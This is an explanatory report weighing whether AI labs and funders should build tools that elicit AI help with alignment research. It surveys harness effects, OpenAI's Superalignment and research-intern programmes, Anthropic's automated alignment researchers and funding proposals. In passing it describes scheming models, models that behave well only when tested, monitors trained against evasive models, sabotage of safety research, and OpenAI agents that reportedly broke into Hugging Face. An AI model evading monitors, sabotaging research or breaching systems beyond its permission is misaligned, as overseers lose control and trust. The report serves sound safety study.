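# Whether AI Labs and Funders Should Invest in Tools That Make AI Better at Alignment Research

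## What elicitation tooling is, and what the investment decision involves

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and of checking that they do. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, for any purpose. AI models already help with both, and there are two ways to get more alignment research out of them. A company can train a more capable model, which is expensive and tends to improve many abilities at once, including dangerous ones. Or people can get an existing model to apply the abilities it already has to alignment research, using better instructions, better surrounding software and perhaps some light extra training. This second approach is called elicitation. The investment decision is whether AI companies (usually called "labs") and the foundations and government bodies that fund safety work should put money and staff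 into elicitation tools for alignment research. People with similar views of AI's dangers disagree about this.

A language model's abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that a lab sets during a long and expensive training run. Most elicitation doesn't change the weights. The cheapest kind is to improve the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives. A scaffold, or harness, is software around the model that supplies tools, stores memory between steps, sets a workflow, and sometimes runs several copies of the model as agents that pass work to one another. Fine-tuning does change the weights, by briefly continuing the training on a comparatively small set of examples. Light fine-tuning counts as elicitation when it mainly brings out skills that the model already had.

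### One model under two harnesses

A harness can greatly affect how well a model performs. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. It also condenses long histories so that earlier work stays usable, a feature called compaction. The weights were the same in both tests, and the higher score cost less to achieve, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

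Those two results come from different settings for how long the model reasons, but the gap hardly shrinks when the settings match. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness.

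OpenAI had described the mechanism two months earlier for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see a record of its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

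A better model also matters. Sol scored 7.8% on the Standard harness, so switching from Sol to Astra added about 55 points, and changing the harness added another 37.

We shouldn't expect gains of that size from just any clever scaffold. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and ships them that way in its own products, so the Provider Adapter partly restored the conditions they were trained for. The games also have fixed rules and a score, and ARC Prize itself stresses that they lack the open-endedness of the real world, where most research happens. The example shows that the same weights can look mediocre or excellent depending on the software around them, but we can't tell from a benchmark of puzzle games how much alignment research would gain.

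### Tools aimed at alignment research

Alignment-specific tooling applies the same idea to safety research. The most ambitious version is a scaffold in which several agents do the research. Anthropic's April 2026 post *Automated Alignment Researchers*, reprinted in the personal zine Fred Talks (2026), is about language models working on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check themselves.

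Datasets are humbler and may outlast any one scaffold. Published papers record finished results and leave out most of how researchers reached them. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), the work of a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, therefore proposes that fields which want automation should save and share their working notes and conversations for future models to train on. Unpublished work has a use as well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk both hold research that they never released, and a model that has not seen it could try to reproduce the findings. This idea comes from Greenblatt and Stastny, who discuss what it would take to hand safety work over to AI in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*

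An early fine-tuned assistant found faults, which is one small part of a researcher's job. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike (2023), then at OpenAI, described a language model that wrote critiques of text summaries. People who read the critiques found more flaws than people who worked without them, though he called the effect fairly slight. It held for summaries written by AI, summaries written by people, and summaries in which people had deliberately put a subtle flaw. Abram Demski's *LLMs for Alignment Research* suggests a more elaborate assistant, a language model connected to theorem-proving software so that it can turn parts of a researcher's informal argument into axioms and proofs.

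A training environment gives a model a task and a scoring rule so that it can learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Building one from safety work requires finding safety tasks that can be scored. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists several in its research agenda. Its *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* invites work on environments or datasets that would teach models, for instance, to detect software vulnerabilities or spot messages hidden in ordinary text.

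Auditing tools look for faults in other models. AISI's agenda mentions interrogator agents, which question a model to expose bad behaviour. It also describes an exercise by Marks and colleagues that shows how one might score such an agent. One team builds a model with a deliberate misalignment, and other teams try to detect it. Unlike most alignment work, this exercise has a right answer, which the builders know, so an automated auditor could take the test on the same terms as the human teams.

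### Where elicitation shades into capability

The distinction between drawing out an ability and adding one is less firm than the definition implies. Greenblatt and Stastny, who rely on it, concede that when a model does a task badly, it is often unclear whether the model failed to apply an ability it had or did not know how to do the task. They suspect that practical methods will often help without separating the two.

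ARC Prize's tests include a borderline case. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote small programs for each game. For one maze, it built a navigation program, then added rules for combat, then a model of the moving patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Whether the sandbox elicited an ability or supplied one seems to depend only on how those words are defined.

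Training environments are further towards capability, since enough practice can give a model skills that were not already in its weights. The models with narrow capability profiles on AISI's list are further still, because developing them means making a different model. A capability profile is the pattern of what a model does well and badly, as distinct from its overall level. One suggested project is to study how far highly specialised models can go, such as small ones trained only for coding.

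For a funder, a tool's label matters less than who else benefits from it. The part of a tool's benefit that goes to capabilities research is its spillover. Better memory management for agents, which transformed Astra's scores, would help a team trying to build a stronger model about as much as a team trying to align one. A collection of worked examples of alignment arguments would presumably help the first team much less. Greenblatt and Stastny argue that making models more useful across the board would speed up AI progress, and they mostly recommend narrower improvements.

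### A period when models are useful and not yet too dangerous

In 2022 Leike gave the standard early statement of the idea of using AI to align AI. He proposed that the field aim for a minimal viable product, the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product that does the job. This would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align its more capable successors. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try more things in parallel, and people would only have to recognise a good proposal, which he thought was easier than inventing one. Leike recognised from the start that the main drawback was that a similarly designed system might speed up AI progress more than it sped up alignment.

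Differential technological development is the broader principle that the order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as whether they arrive, so people should try to develop protective technologies sooner relative to dangerous ones. In AI, this is called differential acceleration, which means speeding up safety work more than the dangerous capabilities it must stay ahead of. Forethought sees a practical advantage in this approach because a group can usually speed up a helpful application on its own, whereas delaying a harmful one may require many parties to agree.

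Both ideas assume a period when AI can do valuable safety work but cannot yet do irreparable harm. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this period a sweet spot in *AI for AI safety*. It begins when models are capable enough to radically improve safety, if people succeed in eliciting those abilities, and ends when models can disempower humanity despite the countermeasures in place.

If good elicitation tools let a weaker model do alignment research that would otherwise have needed a stronger one, the useful period starts sooner. Greenblatt and Stastny see a further benefit in using the weaker model, because they expect less capable systems to be less likely to scheme, that is, to feign good behaviour while pursuing aims of their own. Spillover, though, makes the period end sooner. In a hypothetical case, a tool that brought the start forward by six months and the end by two would lengthen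 the period by four months, but it would shorten the period by four months if it brought the start forward by two and the end by six.

Carlsmith thinks it is unclear whether the period will come at all, let alone last, and he notes that models in it could probably also drive rapid capabilities progress if someone used them for that. OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan, in a passage that the blogger dmm quotes, allowed that the least capable models able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned. This concern can support investing in tools as well as count against it. If models become useful only at a dangerous level of ability, lowering the level at which they become useful is one of the few ways to create a safe period. That works only if the tool does not also make the models more dangerous.

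### What a lab or a funder has to decide

A lab decides how to divide its existing resources. It can assign engineers to build research scaffolds and auditing tools, reserve computing power for agents that run alignment experiments, and add safety environments to the training of its next model. The last of these is hard for outsiders because it requires control of the training run. Each option takes resources from products, capabilities research, and other safety work, since an engineer who is building a scaffold is not running alignment experiments.

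Funders such as foundations and public bodies can make grants for datasets, benchmarks and scaffolds, give researchers compute credits (prepaid access to models and hardware), and offer prizes. Forethought points out that a prize for a good benchmark may achieve more than paying directly for data. The tools that funders pay for are mostly built around models that somebody else controls and keeps replacing. Forethought accepts that the next generation of models may make a given scaffold obsolete, but thinks the money can still be well spent if the gain comes during a critical period or helps produce data that keeps its value.

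Much of the disagreement over such spending is about whether the tools work. A harness that helps a model keep track of a game may not help it choose a research question worth a month of experiments, and a funder who doubts that it will has no reason to invest.

People who expect real gains still disagree about how much would spill over into capabilities work. Demski asks for models that are comparatively more useful for safety than for capabilities. That comparative advantage is hard to achieve, and *Anti-Slop Interventions?* starts from the observation that most research has both kinds of use in practice. Forecasts give little help because, as *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* points out, several prominent ones treat AI research and development as a single block and do not predict which branch will be automated first.

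The tools might also appear without this investment. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote that safety research probably causes only a small share of total capabilities progress by accident, and that others would have made some of those advances regardless. The essay rejects this as a justification for pushing capabilities, arguing that markets leave gaps for longer than people assume. Anyone who uses Christiano's reasoning to defend tool-building also has to apply it to the benefits. If a competitor would have released the same tool next month, building it does little harm and brings little benefit. Forethought guesses that outside money can advance the most commercially obvious applications by only weeks or months, and less obvious ones by many months or even years.

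Even if a tool works, has little spillover and would not otherwise exist, it may produce research that nobody should rely on. Leike raised this problem with his own proposal in a 2023 talk. Training rewards a model for alignment ideas that look good to people, and some of those ideas could have a fundamental flaw that people would struggle to find. He hoped AI assistants could point out such flaws for people to confirm, but he considered knowing when to trust the assistants one of the core unsolved problems.

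## The laboratories' plan to have their own models do alignment research

In July 2023, OpenAI turned Leike's idea of using AI to align AI into a company programme. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder and its chief scientist at the time. The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence, AI much smarter than people. It gave itself four years, until July 2027.

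Under this plan, AI systems would do most of the work. Episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (2023), an interview with Leike, describes building a trustworthy automated researcher first and then using it to solve the rest of the problem. Most of the programme of Leike's team was therefore about making sure that the first automated researcher was well aligned. Other AI systems would help to score its work on tasks that people find hard to judge. The team would also study how models generalise from supervised tasks to tasks that nobody can supervise. Automated tools would then search the trained model's behaviour and internal workings for faults. As a last check, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them.

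Superalignment was dedicated to alignment from the start, and OpenAI kept it separate from its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. The company also set a demanding standard for success. The evidence had to convince machine-learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved.

### The promised 20% of compute

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the compute (processing power) it had secured by then on superintelligence alignment over the next four years. The team responsible for this work no longer existed less than a year later. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never got close to that share. It had about 25 people by the end and drew on the ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Executives routinely turned down its requests for more. Leike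 resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

Five sources said that the team's access to compute got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, while one said that the team had lacked compute from the beginning. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, and Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its broader research.

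Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how one reads it. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it would get 20% each year, 5% a year, or almost everything in the final year. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported in August that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had reaffirmed the 20% in a letter to US senators and said it was for "safety-related research". In a post that NDTV reproduced, Altman wrote that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company".

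The 2023 announcement partly supports Altman, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than safety. If all safety work counted, making a chatbot refuse harmful requests might qualify. The promise also covers only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it becomes a smaller share of the company's total as that total grows. And if the literal deadline is July 2027, OpenAI could still meet it. The pledge had no annual schedule and no agreed way of counting, so the team had very little to hold the company to.

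### OpenAI's research intern and its 2028 researcher

OpenAI's current goal is to automate AI research in general. In October 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented a roadmap that, as The Decoder reported, called for a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Altman said at the time that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and that the company might totally fail. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, describes the project as the company's "North Star" for the next few years. Pachocki pictures the result as a whole research lab inside a data centre.

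On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built its automated research intern, a claim that rests on the company's own measurements. It had acknowledged another incident of misalignment the day before, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision, according to Fortune (2026).

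OpenAI presents both systems as useful for alignment. It wants the automated researcher to advance "deep learning and alignment", and says one reason to build it is that automated research could help solve alignment. It connects general research to alignment in a single sentence, saying that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher. The 2023 Superalignment plan was to build an alignment researcher, whereas OpenAI now intends to build a general researcher and give it alignment problems among others. The announcement doesn't mention any scaffold, dataset or training environment made specifically for alignment research, and it gives no staff number, budget or share of compute for that work.

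OpenAI's published figures cover its research as a whole. By mid-August, the median member of the research organisation was using more than $600 of AI output a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users were each using more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. OpenAI sorted the agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and found that high-level planning was still a tiny part of it. It did not sort the output by purpose, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the agents' work was on alignment.

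People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI writes that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace" with capabilities. It also says it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design and build their successors with little human help. Fortune reports that many safety experts fear this process, while some people hope it will produce an alignment breakthrough.

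In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the following week, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads OpenAI analysed, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. OpenAI concluded that compute under new restrictions "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". A lab could evidently shift a lot of compute to alignment experiments within days if it chose to. But the episode also suggests that compute nobody has reserved for alignment does not automatically go there when a lab slows one kind of capabilities work.

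### Why Anthropic is building automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's published programme is more specific to alignment. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives two reasons for it. The first is that frontier models already help build their successors, so alignment research has to find a way to keep up. The second is scalable oversight, since future models might write millions of lines of code that no person can follow. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments with little human help. Anthropic's AARs are copies of its model Claude with a private workspace, a forum for sharing findings, storage for code and a server that scores their ideas. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), a second Anthropic study published in August, again argues that safety research needs automation to keep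 pace as AI begins to build itself.

For the first study, Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision, the problem in the Superalignment team's 2023 paper. A weak model trains a stronger one, much as people may one day have to train AI that is smarter than they are. A single score measures success, so the agents could tell whether an idea had worked without asking anyone. Anthropic also chose the problem because, if the agents found a method that worked across many fields, the company could use it to train later AARs on "fuzzier" tasks that have no such score, such as scoping a research project. Anthropic thinks fuzzy problems come up more often in alignment research than in capabilities research. If that is right, a general research agent that does best on tasks with clear scores will probably help capabilities research more, at least at first.

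Anthropic doesn't expect its agents to have good research taste, an intuitive sense of which ideas are likely to work. It suggests that they might make up for this by trying a very large number of ideas cheaply. People would then spend less time proposing experiments and more time checking that they are sound. The company says that the study does not make Claude a general-purpose alignment scientist and that human oversight is still essential.

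In the second study, the agents had the more practical job of training models to show less of ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth). Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, say they picked these faults partly because public benchmarks for them already exist and partly for safety. On a hard-to-check task, a person with flawed judgement can miss an agent's mistakes, and an objective benchmark reduces that risk. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, AARs search for promising methods and people refine what the AARs find.

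In the April study, nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours, and Anthropic spent about $18,000 on running them and training models, or $22 per agent-hour. In the August study, Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. The $4 covers only the model's output, not the chips on which the agents ran their experiments. Neither figure includes the salaries of the people who built the environment and checked the results, and an hour of an agent's work is not necessarily worth an hour of a researcher's.

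These are prices for single experiments, and the April post gives no staff number or budget for the whole programme. Anthropic began publishing some company-wide figures in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company allocates its compute, how well it oversees its agents, and an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs. The index covers AI research in general, so a rise in it would not mean that Claude was doing more alignment research.

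### Google DeepMind

Of the three companies, Google DeepMind has made the weakest public commitment to automating alignment research. It relies on AI assistance mostly for supervision. Its April 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge another system's work, for instance by arguing against each other so that a person can see the weak points in each answer. The paper also considers what would happen if automated research made AI progress so fast that people had little time to notice and fix new problems. In that case, AI might have to take over more of the safety work. Google DeepMind thinks its approach could be adapted to produce an AI safety researcher, though that was not its main purpose. The paper sets no target date for such a system and commits no staff or compute to it.

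### The case for doing the work inside a lab

The labs' best argument is that they have access and control that nobody else has. A lab controls its model's main training run and has versions of the model that it never releases. If it keeps the weights private, it also decides who can fine-tune the model and how. One of Anthropic's August experiments used an unreleased version, so no outside group could have run it without Anthropic's cooperation. According to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for ways to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of the company's usual alignment training.

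Access also helps researchers find out when a method doesn't work. The best method from the April study did very well on small public models, but it produced no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. A university team that had only the small models would not have discovered this.

The labs can also point to how few alignment researchers there are. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* gives this as the motive for the April study, since the field has far more open questions than people to work on them. Chen and colleagues describe a slow cycle in which a researcher proposes a method, runs the experiment, and checks that the improvement holds elsewhere and hasn't damaged the model's other abilities. Human time limits the pace. Training a new researcher takes years, but a lab with spare chips can start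 another hundred agents in an afternoon. OpenAI's 2023 plan to scale up its automated researcher with vast amounts of compute also relied on substituting chips for people.

Anthropic's own experiments weaken the part of this argument about access. Both studies came out of its Fellows programme, which uses publicly available models for all its projects, and the company has released the code and data from the April study. In the main August experiments, each training method got about half an hour on one chip. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, so at $4 per agent-hour they would have cost at most $960 per fault, before adding the chips and the initial literature review. Many foundations could afford that. They would have to buy access to Claude like any other customer, at prices and on terms that Anthropic could change, but they would not need its weights. A lab's privileged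 access seems essential for testing a method on a production model and for changing how the next model is trained, but much less important for finding candidate methods.

Access also doesn't guarantee that a lab will use it for alignment. The Superalignment team worked inside a leading lab and was co-led by one of the company's founders, but according to Kahn's sources, it could not get the compute it had been promised.

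### Alignment teams that also work on the product

The people who would build these tools also help to make the labs' products. Anthropic's alignment team develops methods, environments and datasets for training Claude and works on the assistant's "ideal persona", according to its team page, *Alignment*. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a team that studies how to make models understand what users are asking for and report honestly on what they did. The team publishes its results and puts promising techniques into the models that OpenAI sells.

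Alignment training can make models safer, and customers want it. A lab could greatly increase its spending on this training without doing much more about the problem Superalignment was meant to solve. The tools for alignment and capabilities research also overlap. OpenAI describes much of AI research as an effort to get improvements in intelligence or performance into its core models, and the coding agents it expects to help with alignment are already speeding up that effort.

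OpenAI's leaders have defended the overlap as good for safety. Kahn reported that, when Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They wanted to put more weight on testing the models under development than on theoretical approaches to aligning future ones. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the change but granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. Anthropic's failed test on Claude Sonnet 4 supports integration, since researchers who work closely with production models will learn sooner which methods fail there. But a team busy with the next release has less time for problems that will only appear in much more capable models.

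OpenAI also says it will slow or halt the development of systems that it cannot adequately safeguard. As evidence, it cites its pause of part of its training in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Some of the paused work later resumed under stronger controls. Such a pause limits the danger from a particular model, but it doesn't determine how much of the remaining research effort goes to alignment.

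Both companies have also started to open their work to outside evaluators. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that will independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and it wants them to monitor figures like those it published in September. Those figures include compute allocation, so outsiders might eventually be able to check how much of Anthropic's computing power goes to safety, which an evaluation of a model's behaviour would not reveal.

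In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi recounts a related criticism from Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. Calvin had listed reasons to doubt Anthropic, including its heavy use of compute to accelerate AI research. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied in the autumn of 2026 with a list of decisions that included supporting SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, delaying a model called Mythos, and contributing 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. thezvi accepts that these decisions came at substantial cost to Anthropic. They are fair evidence that the company will give up money for safety, but they don't address Calvin's complaint about what its compute is for. Funders can't tell from Amodei's list how much of the accelerated research was alignment research.

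## The case for funding tools early, and who pays for them

A lab builds research tools to suit its own models, priorities and release dates. The case for outside money is that some valuable tools would otherwise arrive too late. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt made this argument in March 2025, in Forethought's article on AI tools for existential security, which means protection from risks that threaten humanity's survival or would permanently ruin its prospects. Their argument covers many kinds of AI application, including automated alignment research.

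### Why a few months might matter

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt begin by claiming that some AI applications would make a catastrophe less likely. Forecasting and fact-checking systems could help people spot dangers early. Negotiation and treaty-verification systems could help rival companies or countries reach agreements and trust each other to keep them. Other applications would tackle one danger directly. For example, they write that if AI could do alignment research, meeting the required standard in time might go from practically impossible to achievable with enough compute.

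They then argue that people can speed up the development of these applications. They accept that nobody could advance an important one by decades, because companies tend to build valuable products soon after they become possible. But money and talent are still entering AI because good opportunities remain, so a funder who adds more of either to a neglected area should speed up work there somewhat.

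Even a short gain could matter if it changes which kind of research labs can automate first. Suppose labs could automate capabilities research in month 20 and alignment research in month 22. A tool that brought the alignment date forward by three months would give safety researchers a one-month head start. If alignment research were two years behind, the same tool would still leave it 21 months behind. The argument is strongest if the two dates are close together, and nobody knows whether they are.

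Forethought describes several ways to speed up an application. Funders can pay for data, scaffolds, light extra training and benchmarks. Benchmarks give developers a target and let a model practise against an automatic score, much as the Go program AlphaGo learned from games against itself. Funders can also remove obstacles to adoption, for example by improving a tool's interface or preparing institutions to use it. They can try to influence how companies and governments allocate compute, since that choice will increasingly determine which fields advance as AI takes over more research. The Superalignment team's experience suggests that this last method is the least reliable.

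The last step in the argument is that one organisation can do all this on its own. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that slowing a technology down is harder, since other investors may step in as soon as one withdraws. Slowing it down also creates conflict, whereas almost everyone is happy to see a beneficial application sooner. But the argument omits a drawback of acting alone. If a funder misjudges a tool and it mostly helps capabilities research, the funder could do harm without needing anyone else's agreement.

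Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt consider spillover. They think a negotiation tool would hardly affect the pace of AI development, but automating research in one area may help to automate it in another. In that case, they would weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against the extra preparation the world could do if AI progress were slower. Forethought does not make this comparison for alignment research, so the general case for AI tools is better supported than the case for alignment research tools.

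### The 30% estimate and the replies to it

The article concludes that "perhaps around 30%" of people working on existential risk should focus on such applications now, and that the share could easily be more than half once the applications are a big deal. It gives three reasons: this work can direct far more intellectual labour than one researcher can supply, few people are doing it, and newcomers can work in parallel without competing for the attention of the same few politicians. The 30% figure is a guess, and it covers every application in the article, so the share for alignment research tools alone would be smaller.

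In the forum discussion of the article, one reader put the figure closer to 5%. He expected politicians, academics and businesses to want better forecasts and negotiation tools, so companies would build most of them without help. He thought automated research on AI safety, governance and strategy had weaker commercial backing, and that people already in the field were best placed to help with it. On this view, less of the field should work on AI tools, but most of those who do should work on the kind this report covers.

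The same reader doubted that collecting training data would take much effort. Most organisations already keep their drafts and meeting notes, so someone could ask for them once a model was able to learn from them. But he thought experienced researchers would still be needed to judge an automated researcher's output, since that requires research taste. Security concerns might prevent organisations from pooling their notes, in which case each would train a model on its own files.

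One of the authors replied that eventual demand for a tool was a weak reason not to fund it, because the aim was to get it sooner. He added that the same objection would apply to automated safety research, since the company winning the race has an obvious interest in it. He also thought the reader had focused too narrowly on the field's own documents. International negotiation, for example, needs data that AI safety researchers don't have, and some abilities may depend on finding a way for models to practise against themselves.

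The reader's point about data seems right for documents that already exist, but it is less convincing for material that nobody writes down by default, such as why a researcher dropped an idea after ten minutes. Someone has to decide to record that at the time, so early funding is probably better spent on paying people to create records or grade a model's attempts than on a larger archive.

### Hobbhahn's case for starting with today's models

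Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, made a more practical version of the case in 2025. In a personal post, *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, he argued that it should already be a priority to use AI for safety work, by which he meant monitoring and computer security as well as alignment research.

Hobbhahn distinguishes between automating a pipeline, where people design a procedure and AI carries it out, and automating research, where AI takes over the research itself, including the ideas. In a pipeline, for example, an expert in testing models writes down how to build a good test, and AI builds thousands of them, adapting the details each time. He thought the models of the time were good enough for many pipelines but was much more sceptical that they could automate research.

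He expects research automation to arrive in stages. At first, models work on well-defined projects for half an hour, and their own ideas are mostly useless. Later they work for four hours and have ideas of uneven quality, and then for a day or more on loosely defined projects. Finally, they work for months, with ideas as good as a top researcher's. The systems that labs described in 2026, such as OpenAI's research intern, fall somewhere in the middle.

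Hobbhahn criticises the plan of waiting for an AI as good as a top researcher and then telling it to solve alignment. Developers would need a reason to trust the AI and would have to say what "solve alignment" means. They would also have to judge complicated proposals, which is hard if they haven't already worked out what a good one looks like. Hobbhahn thinks that a period lasting between three months and three years might largely determine how AI turns out. Some preparations can't be rushed once that period starts. Installing secure hardware and changing a company's habits can each take months or years, and a safety team may need to win political support inside its company before it can get compute for a large training run.

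He also thinks the order of the work matters. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested, so researchers need ways to measure or reduce that awareness before they rely on test results. Similarly, a lab that wants one model to watch another must first establish that the watcher is trustworthy. He wants pipelines to be ready when a new model arrives, so that each model can immediately help make its successor safer. He expects later systems to replace almost all of this work, but he thinks a lead of a few months or years would be worth having.

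His concrete projects include:

- **Building evaluations.** In 2022, Anthropic used language models to write large sets of simple test questions. Hobbhahn wants agents to build and maintain complex simulated environments, perhaps a million of them, while people decide which threats to test for. He thinks specialised systems could do this at least one model generation before AI can automate AI research in general.
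- **Training monitors.** A monitor is an AI system that watches another for harmful actions. Hobbhahn thinks that monitors mainly lack varied and realistic practice environments. The ideal is a complex task in which anyone can easily check afterwards whether the model misbehaved, for instance by looking for a particular piece of text in a file. The monitor would then train against a model that is trying to get past it.
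- **Routine interpretability work.** Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. AI can label the internal features that researchers find, check whether the labels are accurate and try small variations on an existing method. Hobbhahn expects entirely new approaches to be much harder to automate.

These projects suit early funding because they have relatively clear measures of success. Their spillover into capabilities work may still be considerable. Hobbhahn notes that, with slight changes, the software that builds evaluations could also produce environments for alignment training. A team working on capabilities would also value a supply of complex tasks with checkable outcomes. The pipelines also offer little help with scalable oversight, where Hobbhahn thinks progress depends mostly on new ideas. He expects many scalable oversight projects to be harder to automate than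 the typical capabilities project.

Hobbhahn sketches a small organisation that a funder could back with $2.5 million to automate one safety method. It would spend $1 million on staff, $1.1 million on compute for experiments and $400,000 on a final series of tests. Each test would cost twice as much as the one before, and the last three would cost $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000. If safety improved predictably with each doubling, the funder would pay for larger runs. Otherwise, it would close the organisation or let it try again with a similar budget. This gives the funder a clear point at which to stop, which research grants often lack. The tests would measure only how well the method improves safety as spending rises, so a funder worried about spillover would need a separate test.

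One commenter doubted that people should attempt this work outside the labs, since it seemed to need frontier models and a lot of compute. Another, who was raising money for an outside organisation, replied that the current obstacle was infrastructure, which could take more than two years to build. He thought good scaffolds might give outside researchers better tools than the labs' own safety teams had. Another objection was that automating experiments but not the underlying theory could set off recursive self-improvement before anyone knew how to keep the result safe.

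### The UK's Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. UK AISI's *How to apply* lists an opening date of 30 July 2025 and a first deadline of 10 September. The fund started with just over £15 million. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, which announced the first 60 grants. The fund had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

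UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million and says researchers can also receive cloud computing and credits for using commercial models. In February the institute planned to open another round in the summer. It now thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, but expects to offer other academic grants.

Most of this money seems to go to alignment research rather than to tools for automating it. The winners work in fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. In one of the three projects that UK AISI highlights, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system that tracks how reliable its information is. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. In another project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems.

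AISI's main concern about automated research in its elicitation agenda is sabotage. It asks for ways to prevent a misaligned model from secretly undermining safety research in ways that people might mistake for ordinary incompetence. Better monitors would help, and they count as alignment-specific tools. AISI also suggests studying large models trained only on text from before language models existed. Such models would have an unusual mix of capabilities, but AISI doesn't present them as a way to automate alignment research.

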